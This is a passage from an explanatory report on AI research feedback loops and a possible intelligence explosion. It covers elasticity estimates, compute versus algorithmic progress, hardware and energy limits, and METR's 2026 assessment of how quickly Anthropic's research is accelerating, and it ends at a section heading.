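Cunningham and colleagues describe AI progress as a network of causes, without assuming that σ, or any other measure of how inputs combine, stays constant. Better algorithms and more training compute make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Limits on human labour, data, experimental compute or the compute for running AI researchers can each weaken part of this loop.

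The strength of a link is its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. The strength of a loop is the product of its links' elasticities. Progress accelerates if a 1 percent rise in efficiency speeds up the discovery of new methods by more than 1 percent in total.

Suppose that a 1 percent rise in efficiency directly speeds up discovery by 0.6 percent, because existing methods help to find new ones, and also gives the laboratory 1 percent more AI labour, which adds another 0.5 percent. The total is 1.1 percent, more than the initial 1 percent rise, so progress accelerates. If AI labour then grows tenfold while experimental compute stays fixed, with a σ of 0.5 and equal weights as in the table above, a further 1 percent of labour adds only about 0.09 percent. The total falls to 0.69 percent, so progress slows down. An outside observer would have seen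 a real acceleration but no sign of how soon it would end.

Such spurts can also end because AI improves only one part of the work. If the code that runs on a chip already uses half of what the chip can do, perfecting the code can at most double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help most where a program can check the result. So algorithms could improve quickly while AI gets better only slowly at work that is hard to grade.

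They also roughly estimate how strong the loop is now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. A one-point gain takes roughly 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency. They assume that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, so 15 percent more efficiency also takes about 15 percent more research inputs. The loop can sustain itself only if each additional point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over 16 points of progress, or 9 percent per point. They think even that figure is probably too high, and conclude that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

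The conclusion depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. If it grows sixfold a year, as Epoch AI's newer estimate suggests, and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls from 15 to about 9 percent, almost exactly the reported gain. If it grows tenfold a year, another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the reported gain. Tadepalli's simulations depend on the same uncertain number. Neither calculation is precise enough to show whether AI research is above or below the threshold, but both place it much closer to the threshold than Naam's estimate of a five- to tenfold shortfall.

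### Whether thinking can replace experiments

A more radical objection is that AI research is computationally irreducible, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for a process whose outcome nobody can find with less work than running it. In one of his examples, a simple rule turns each row of black and white squares into the next, and nobody knows a general way to find the thousandth row without working through the rows before it. Training a neural network looks similar, since nobody can work out the final weights without doing the training. If all of AI research were like this, a laboratory with no spare chips could make no progress until it got some, however brilliant its researchers were.

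But researchers usually need to know whether one method works better than another, not the exact weights that training will produce. The overall result of a process can be easy to predict even when its details are not. Forethought points out that OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A laboratory that can extrapolate this far can run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one large one.

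A crux of the debate, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. Suppose a new method adds 20 percent to the cost of every training run but halves the compute a large model needs to reach a given ability. Researchers who tested it on a small model, where the benefit is still negligible, would have reason to reject it. They could try to spot such methods by measuring how the gap between the new method and the old one changes across small models, but extrapolating from this becomes risky when the target model is a thousand times larger. Algorithms whose benefits depend on scale are therefore the strongest argument that research needs large experiments.

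Forethought lists other ways abundant AI labour could save compute. AI researchers could find bugs before a run starts, stop the run as soon as the result is clear, compare each result with all earlier ones, and choose more promising ideas to test. They could also work on instructions and tools for existing models, which involves little model training.

Many of these savings can happen only once. If a third of experiments fail because of avoidable bugs, removing every bug yields 50 percent more useful results from the same chips, but that gain can't be repeated the next year. Careful design can therefore make research much faster on a laboratory's existing chips without making it accelerate. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware needs savings that keep growing, and the most plausible source is continued improvement in algorithms, which reduces the computation each experiment needs.

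### Waiting for chips and power

Even if better software were enough to design a far more capable AI, a laboratory would still need the hardware to run it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the two requirements separately.

On the software side, Burtsev uses a reproduction number like the one for an infectious disease. It is the amount by which a gain in ability raises later research productivity, divided by the amount by which that gain makes further progress harder. If a gain raises productivity by 6 percent and makes progress 4 percent harder, the number is 1.5, and the gain grows by at most 1.5-fold from one development cycle to the next. If each cycle takes half a year, the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however much research the laboratory does.

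Gains can also grow by spreading between laboratories. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, and improvements from the other add 0.4. Together they reach 1.1 and can sustain acceleration, which neither could do alone. This fits Hanson's expectation that progress would come from many teams at once.

The model also includes physical headroom, which is available computing capacity divided by the capacity that AI of a given ability needs. Burtsev marks two levels of ability, one broadly competent and one far beyond it, and assumes for illustration that the higher level takes a hundred times as much compute. Capacity grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28 percent. If there is no spare capacity when AI reaches the lower level, the wait for the higher one is

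ln(100)/0.25 ≈ 18.4 years

The hundredfold requirement already accounts for the algorithmic savings that Burtsev assumes, so subtracting them again would count them twice. Further savings would shorten the wait, to about nine years if they cut the requirement to tenfold.

Starting with spare compute also reduces the delay from building hardware. In the scenario that Burtsev uses, software progress alone takes almost twelve years to go from the lower level to the higher one. With eight times the compute needed for the lower level at the start, the build-out takes about ten years, so hardware causes no delay. With only twice the necessary compute, the build-out takes nearly sixteen years and delays the higher level by about four.

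Burtsev offers these figures as illustrations, and the assumed growth is far below the recent rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which would produce a hundredfold expansion in less than four years. The expansion would take 18 years only if growth slowed drastically, perhaps because of shortages of power, money or public consent. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition already led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

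Power also limits how quickly a laboratory can finish each round of improvement. A chip today performs about 10¹³ operations per joule (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*). At that efficiency, a 100-megawatt data centre can perform at most 10²¹ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes at least 28 hours. To finish the run in a minute, the laboratory would need about 1,700 times as much power, or an equal gain from better chips and algorithms. If power is limited, each operation takes some minimum energy and each round takes some minimum number of operations, then rounds can't keep shrinking towards zero, however intelligent the researchers are. Growth on that hardware would therefore fail Ord's condition for a singularity.

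### Three loops that feed one another

AI can also help expand the hardware. Besides the software loop, Forethought describes one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. It measures their combined effect in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth before physical limits |
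|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a new model | about 50 percent | roughly 10¹²- to 10¹³-fold |
| Chip design | many months to adapt factories and make the chips | about 65 percent | roughly 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | years to build factories | about 80 percent | roughly 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The slowest loop, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, is the most likely to accelerate. Software progress must continue even as new ideas get harder to find, while twice as many robots and factories can build roughly twice as many more without any new ideas. Any improvement in the robots then speeds up the next round of building. For chip design, Forethought relies on the historical record, in which each doubling of research effort produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, though it expects a smaller gain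 when only the thinking part of that effort grows.

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip design together, and about 90 percent for all three loops. These figures are judgements that leave out regulation and conflict. On these estimates, an intelligence explosion could still happen if a software explosion failed. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software rapidly improves by a factor of about a thousand and then stalls, and progress is slow until the hardware loops accelerate. In another, the software explosion goes far enough for AI to shorten the hardware delays before software stalls. The second scenario is the strongest plausible form of the workaround claim, because intelligence overcomes the shortage of factories by finding faster ways to build them.

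### How much room is left

Davidson and colleagues base their software estimate on human learning. They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by adulthood, and assume that training an AI of roughly human ability would take 10²⁹. If each operation is equally useful, matching the brain's efficiency would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵. They guess that better data and algorithms than the brain's could reduce it by a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹². The midpoint for the combined reduction is a factor of about 10¹³.

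The figure of 10²⁹ may be too high. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If AI able to automate research also took only 10²⁶, matching the brain would save a factor of 100, and the total would fall from 10¹³ to 10¹⁰. That would still be vast, but most of it comes from the guess about how far algorithms could surpass the brain.

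The estimate for chips has a firmer basis in physics. At room temperature, the Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Davidson and colleagues assume ten erasures per operation, so an ideal chip could perform about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, three million times as many as today. They expect only about a 200-fold gain from the present kind of chip, so the rest would require new technology. Cannell's argument about the complexity of multiplication suggests that ten erasures is too few. With a thousand erasures per operation, the possible gain would be only 30,000-fold. Reversible computers might exceed either limit, but nobody has shown that they would be practical at this scale.

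Davidson and colleagues use available energy to estimate the limits on chip production. They estimate that AI used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, a share that could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy the economy captures about 3,000-fold. Together, these would give AI about 300,000 times as much energy. Capturing all of the sun's output in space would multiply that by another billion. None of these limits would stop AI progress in the near future, and the delay in approaching them matters much more.

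### Factories that build factories

A 300,000-fold expansion takes about 18 doublings. That would take 18 years if robots and factories doubled once a year, or four and a half years if they doubled every three months. Forethought thinks much shorter doubling times may be physically possible, because a population of fruit flies can double in days, and each new fly's brain is a small computer. It concedes that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs as a chip can, and that building general-purpose chips may take longer.

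Fruit flies also have an advantage over an expanding industry because they eat sugar that plants have already made, whereas a robot economy has to build its own energy supply as it grows. How fast it can grow depends partly on the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. If a solar panel takes a year and the economy spends all its energy on making more panels, its capacity doubles in about eight months. If mines, robots, chip factories and AI itself use three-quarters of the energy, doubling takes about two years and nine months.

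The answer therefore depends on what the payback time includes. Expansion looks much faster if the figure covers only the panel than if it also covers the mines and factories needed to sustain that expansion. An economy could exceed this limit for a while by burning gas or coal, and AI might design panels that take far less energy to make. But engineers would have to build and test those designs, and the new panels would have to replace or outnumber the old ones before the whole system could double faster.

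## Measurements of where past AI progress came from

A forecast of how fast AI could improve without new chips depends on how much new chips contributed to past progress. Researchers usually count the compute that went into successive models, calculate how much improvement the extra compute should have produced, and attribute the rest to algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress in this sense includes new network designs, better training data, and anything else that isn't compute.

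### How Epoch AI separates compute from methods

Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold gain each year draws on 179 models and their scores on 38 tests. A statistical model first places them all on one scale of capability, on which GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI then assumes that

C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods.

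Epoch AI estimated k from three families of Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same methods and varied the compute, so compute should account for the differences. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to the score. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Matching a year's gain with compute alone would have required about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

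Leading models gained about 0.55 a year in total, so better methods produced a little over half of their progress. But this estimate depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency, while the Llama 3.1 family gives a k of 0.12 and a gain of about twentyfold. A lower k implies a larger gain because if compute helped less, methods must have contributed more. Epoch AI's full range for the yearly efficiency gain runs from 1, which would mean no improvement, to 50.

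The equation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which Epoch AI lacked the data to test. If the assumption is wrong, there is more than one correct way to divide progress between methods and compute. Suppose a new method is worth a doubling of compute in small runs and an eightfold increase in large ones. A laboratory adopts it and also trains with ten times as much compute. Together, these changes are worth an 80-fold increase in compute with the old method. If the laboratory changes its method first, the method contributes a factor of 2 and the compute a factor of 40. If it increases compute first, the compute contributes a factor of 10 and the method a factor of 8.

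### Estimates from twofold to sixtyfold a year

Some estimates are much higher than Epoch AI's. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an already achieved level of ability falls. For each level, the author fitted a line through the models released from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgement. The author expected a fall of perhaps 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

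A reader of the forum version of the post objected that a few models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, largely determine the result. Their developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and measuring from such models exaggerates later progress. If one company uses ten times the compute it needs, and another matches its model a year later with methods five times more efficient than the previous year's best, the measured gain is 50-fold. Dropping two data points lowered the average from 60-fold to about 44-fold but left the median unchanged. Some newer models also reach high scores by reasoning at length before they answer, which moves part of the computation from training to use. The 16- to 60-fold range therefore describes how quickly latecomers can reproduce an ability with less training, and probably overstates how quickly the best methods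 improve.

At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, with nanochat, a recent small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold fall in seven years. The essay gives guesses for how much each cause contributed: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms, and 2.5 from tailoring the program more closely to the chips. The factors other than hardware multiply to 100, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

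Data is the largest item in that breakdown. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that most software progress may come from better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misnomer. Designing better data can take intelligence, but producing it can also take thousands of hours of paid expert work, or a lot of compute if other models write it.

The essay also warns of double counting. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60 percent of the time. The company buys more chips, and the figure drops to 40 percent because the chips have to wait for one another. Engineers then bring it back to 60 percent and might report a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But multiplying that gain by the growth in chips overstates the total, because each chip does no more useful work than before the purchase. The essay suggests that this may inflate Amodei's 2025 estimate of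 about fourfold a year.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Outsiders usually have to guess how much compute a leading model took, but Kaplan doesn't, which gives some weight to the statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said on the same day that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If they overestimate it more for new models than for old ones, they also underestimate the contribution of better methods. For example, if a database lists a new model at three times its true compute and older models correctly, the real gain in efficiency is three times the calculated one.

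Some Claude models that advanced the frontier stayed below Kaplan's limit of 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that the limit covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding the limit in any single training run.

According to 机器之心, three Claude Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 had practically the same pretraining loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, meaning it predicted text better, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Much of the improvement must therefore have come after pretraining, especially from reinforcement learning. These figures don't show how much came from better reinforcement learning methods and how much from more reinforcement learning.

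Kaplan compared methods with the compute used in training runs, which excludes most research compute. Suppose a laboratory uses 10²⁷ operations on experiments and finds a method that halves the compute needed for a 10²⁶-operation training run. Anyone who looks only at the new run will see less compute and a better algorithm, although the laboratory used ten times the old run's compute to find the method. The disclosure is good evidence that training runs did not have to grow much for models to improve, but it is little evidence of how fast methods would have improved with fewer chips for experiments.

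### Gains that appear only at scale

A widely cited study from 2024 estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions produced this gain.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* first took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the change from the LSTM to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates for better data and other untested improvements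 included, the total efficiency gain was less than 100-fold.

They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million weights. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

The gap widens because one method's loss falls faster with compute than the other's. The part of the loss above a floor that no method can get below shrinks roughly as C^(−α), where C is now compute and α measures how quickly a method benefits from more of it. If a new method has a larger exponent α′ and the two are otherwise equal, it matches the old method with C^(α/α′) operations, a saving of a factor of C^(1 − α/α′). If α is nine-tenths of α′, this factor is C^0.1, which grows by 26 percent with every tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues found a difference of this kind between LSTMs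 and Transformers but almost none between early and modern Transformers, so the refinements they tested from the years after 2017 help about as much at small scale as at large.

The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers split compute between network size and training text. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger network on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger networks. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that the network and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The earlier advice wasted little compute in small runs and much more in large ones.

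Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. At that scale, moving from the LSTM to the Transformer multiplies training efficiency by 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7, and everything else they counted by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, which are scale-dependent, make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, where a hundredfold gain counts as two tenfold gains. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ operations, the whole period may have brought a gain of just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give in a decade.

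The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which old method one compares with. Suppose developers invent nothing new and keep training the same kind of Transformer, one with a refinement that halves its compute needs, on ever larger amounts of compute. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, but it stays twice as efficient as a Transformer without the refinement, so annual progress measured against that Transformer is zero.

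These results involve a long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments was tiny by 2023 standards, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the factor of 352 considerably. Few researchers have tried to optimize large LSTMs, so the real gap may be smaller. The factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and the older estimate of 22,000 may come from better data or inventions outside the study, or the older estimate may be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that it is about ten times too high, which would account for the whole difference. Their study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, so it doesn't contradict Kaplan's account of the years since.

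### Davidson's reply

If much of the measured progress came from running old ideas on more chips, it would not continue on a fixed stock of chips. This matters for a software-only intelligence explosion because forecasters estimate the returns ratio *r* partly from measured gains in efficiency. In Davidson's hypothetical example, mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each word, improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. A forecaster who uses the fourfold figure will set *r* too high if compute is about to stop growing.

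Davidson accepts the objection but argues that the error is probably small, because companies are likely to compare each new model with one from a few months or a year before. If the advantage of mixture of experts grows steadily between Davidson's two figures, a threefold increase in compute inflates the measured gain by about 13 percent, while a thousandfold increase more than doubles the measured gain. Comparing two recent models also avoids the largest distortion Gundlach and colleagues found, the Transformer's widening lead over the LSTM, because both models are Transformers.

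Even a small correction can change whether *r* implies acceleration. In Davidson's example of an invented company, holding compute fixed lowers the yearly gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, which reduces the growth rate of efficiency by 24 percent. The same reduction would lower an *r* of 2 to about 1.5, which still implies acceleration, but it would lower an *r* of 1.2, the median that Davidson and Houlden use, to 0.91, which does not. Because the example's numbers are made up, Davidson asks companies to publish real ones.

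Scale dependence can also make research look less productive than it is, if the best ideas show little benefit until someone tries them in a large run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale dependence can support an argument for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

### The cost of training Claude in 1946

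Hardware has a longer record than language models. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* uses that record to estimate what a modern model would have cost the founder of information theory. The calculation assumes that training takes 10²⁶ operations and that the methods and data already exist. For the two older machines, it finds the cost per operation by adding the purchase price to the cost of electricity over the machine's working life, dividing by the operations performed, and adjusting for inflation. For 2026, it uses the rental price of an Nvidia H100 chip.

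| Machine | Cost at the time | Useful operations for that cost | Cost of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | about $720,000 for nine years | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | $9 billion trillion |
| Titan, 2012 | about $127 million for seven years | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | $12 billion |
| H100, 2026 | $1.50 for an hour | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | $105 million |

ENIAC, the first programmable, general-purpose electronic computer, performed about 500 operations a second. Shannon would have needed 700 trillion ENIACs running for nine years, at a cost of 70 million times the present output of the world economy. The calculation assumes that Titan, the most powerful supercomputer of its day, runs at a quarter of its top speed and the H100 at 40 percent.

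The cost fell about 114-fold between 2012 and 2026. MIT FutureTech gives the earlier fall as "719 trillion-fold", but its own dollar figures imply a fall of about 719 billion-fold. This error also affects its claim that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment between 1946 and 2012. With the corrected figure, efficiency grew about 1.7 times as much.

The correction matters less than it seems to, because the investment figures appear to measure compute rather than money. MIT FutureTech assumes growth of 1.5-fold a year until 2012 and 4.3-fold a year since. The second rate is close to the 4.1-fold yearly growth in training compute that Gundlach and colleagues cite. If both rates describe compute, the amount used in notable models rose about 420-billion-fold by 2012 while its price fell 719-billion-fold, so cheaper hardware could account for all of the growth. Since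 2012, compute has risen about 740-million-fold. Cheaper hardware explains only a factor of 114, and higher spending explains the remaining factor of about 6.5 million.

The assumption of 10²⁶ operations conflicts with Kaplan's disclosure that most of the 2026 Claude models took fewer. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have taken more, and guesses that some Opus models took less than 10²⁶ and others more. For an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic as saying that it was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At MIT FutureTech's price, $30 million buys about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the true figure for Opus is also about a third of the assumed one, all three costs fall by about two-thirds, but the ratios between them stay the same.

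### Whether the ideas were waiting for the machines

MIT FutureTech argues that researchers had many of the essential ideas long before they had the machines to use them. In 1948 Shannon showed how to predict the next piece of an English text from what came before, and introduced the measure that underlies today's pretraining loss. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an artificial neuron, in 1957 and was discussing deep networks by 1962. Several people discovered early versions of backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight, before it became widely used in the 1980s. In 1990 the engineers Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that slow computers were keeping networks small.

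The claim is clearly right for Shannon's time. The $9 billion trillion cost already assumes the methods of 2026. Even if Shannon had improved on those methods by a further factor of 22,000, training would still have cost more than 3,000 times the world's present annual output. No plausible improvement in methods could have made up for hardware as limited as ENIAC, which sets a clear limit on the workaround claim.

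By 2012 the claim is much weaker. A rich government could have paid Titan's $12 billion, but that figure assumes today's methods. Using the methods of 2012 would have multiplied the cost by at least 3,360, to about $40 trillion. The multiplier is a minimum because the LSTM falls further behind as training runs get larger. So a government that wanted such a model in 2012 needed new ideas at least as much as new chips.

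MIT FutureTech replies that researchers would have found those ideas sooner with more computing power. The Chinchilla correction fits this well, because the mistake mattered only in large runs and finding it took many of them. Multi-query attention, a memory-saving method that Josephson discusses, fits too. Researchers introduced it in 2019 but tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its value became clear only as models grew.

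The Transformer, the most valuable of these ideas, fits less well. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, it was already 8 to 29 times as efficient as the LSTM in networks with at most 29 million weights. Even if the largest of those training runs took 10¹⁸ operations, Titan could have completed it in about two and a half minutes. The hardware to show that Transformers were better therefore existed in 2012, five years before anyone published the design. During those years the field lacked the idea, though more compute might have brought the discovery forward by drawing more people into the field.

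### A forecast for slower growth in compute

If spending on training kept growing at its recent rate, it would exceed the output of the world economy by 2040, according to MIT FutureTech. Unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, compute growth has to slow before then. Whitfill and colleagues estimate how much this slowdown would delay progress, measured by the length of tasks AI can complete (its time horizon).

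Their model has two parts. Time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Efficiency improves as in Jones's equation, except that the only input to research is compute for experiments. In the long run, efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as research compute, where λ and β again describe duplicated work and ideas that get harder to find. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a laboratory's compute,

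growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the effect of better methods found through more experiments. All progress in the model comes from compute by one route or the other, so if compute grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the time horizon. A time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

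Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, under which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. Completing them 80 percent of the time would come seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because higher reliability takes longer to reach, so more of the progress has to happen while compute is growing slowly.

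Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Methods are roughly constant within each family. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both, and a single slope accounted for about 91 percent of the variation, though the curve flattened slightly for the largest models. This supports the assumption that γ is constant. It doesn't test the more important assumption that research depends only on compute, which they call contestable and adopt partly because it simplifies the mathematics.

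Recent progress hasn't been as steady as the model requires either. Epoch AI found that the pace of improvement roughly doubled around April 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models appeared. However, its test also detects an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that contain none. The length of tasks that Anthropic's models can complete rose from an hour and a half to twelve hours in one year, which implies a doubling every four months rather than every seven. If compute did not start growing faster at the same time, better methods must have added something that the model leaves out.

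In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour as a second input. Suppose that labour and compute matter equally for research, that λ/β is 1, and that both inputs have been growing at the same rate. If compute growth then halves while labour keeps growing at the same rate, the growth rate of the time horizon falls by 37.5 percent instead of 50, and a seven-month doubling time lengthens to about eleven. To prevent any slowdown, labour would have to grow 2.5 times as fast as before. No laboratory could hire that fast for long, but AI systems might supply the extra labour if the laboratory had enough chips to run them.

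## What AI laboratories show in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were supplying some of that extra labour. They wrote code, set up experiments and monitored training runs at the leading laboratories, and several companies published figures on how much this helped. Anthropic also let an outside group examine its internal records.

### METR's access to Anthropic

The outside group was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though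 Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

METR saw test scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and learned when most of the company's employees could start using them. The dates matter because an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to those models.

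Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the details could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore can't see the estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

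### A year's progress that would have taken two

Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of their case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. As with Ord's chess ratings, a change of scale can make steady progress look like acceleration.

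METR's figure drops to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

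The scores of newer, unreleased models strengthen the case because they continue the steeper trend, which is hard to explain as a single jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could see one sudden jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. The unreleased models' scores also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

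Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

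These trends show how fast scores rose but can't show why, and they mostly cover tasks with clear right answers.

### How METR attributed 80 percent to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, by October 2026. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

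AI could have helped by letting researchers try more ideas. One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People are poor judges of how long a job would have taken without help, and a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

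Counts of code have similar limits. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as much code a day as in earlier years, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a METR researcher, calculated from the same figure that coding agents had more than doubled how much work an Anthropic researcher gets done (Kwa 2026). The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

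A randomised experiment gives better evidence of cause. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with each randomly assigned one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the assignment was random, the newer model is the likely reason for the difference. But this was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two AI models, so it didn't measure how much faster either is than working without AI. The task also gave researchers a clear score quickly, whereas much of AI research consists of deciding what to try next.

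*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The evidence for that finding would bear directly on the dispute between the two views if it were public, but Anthropic removed much of it.

### Tadepalli's reanalysis

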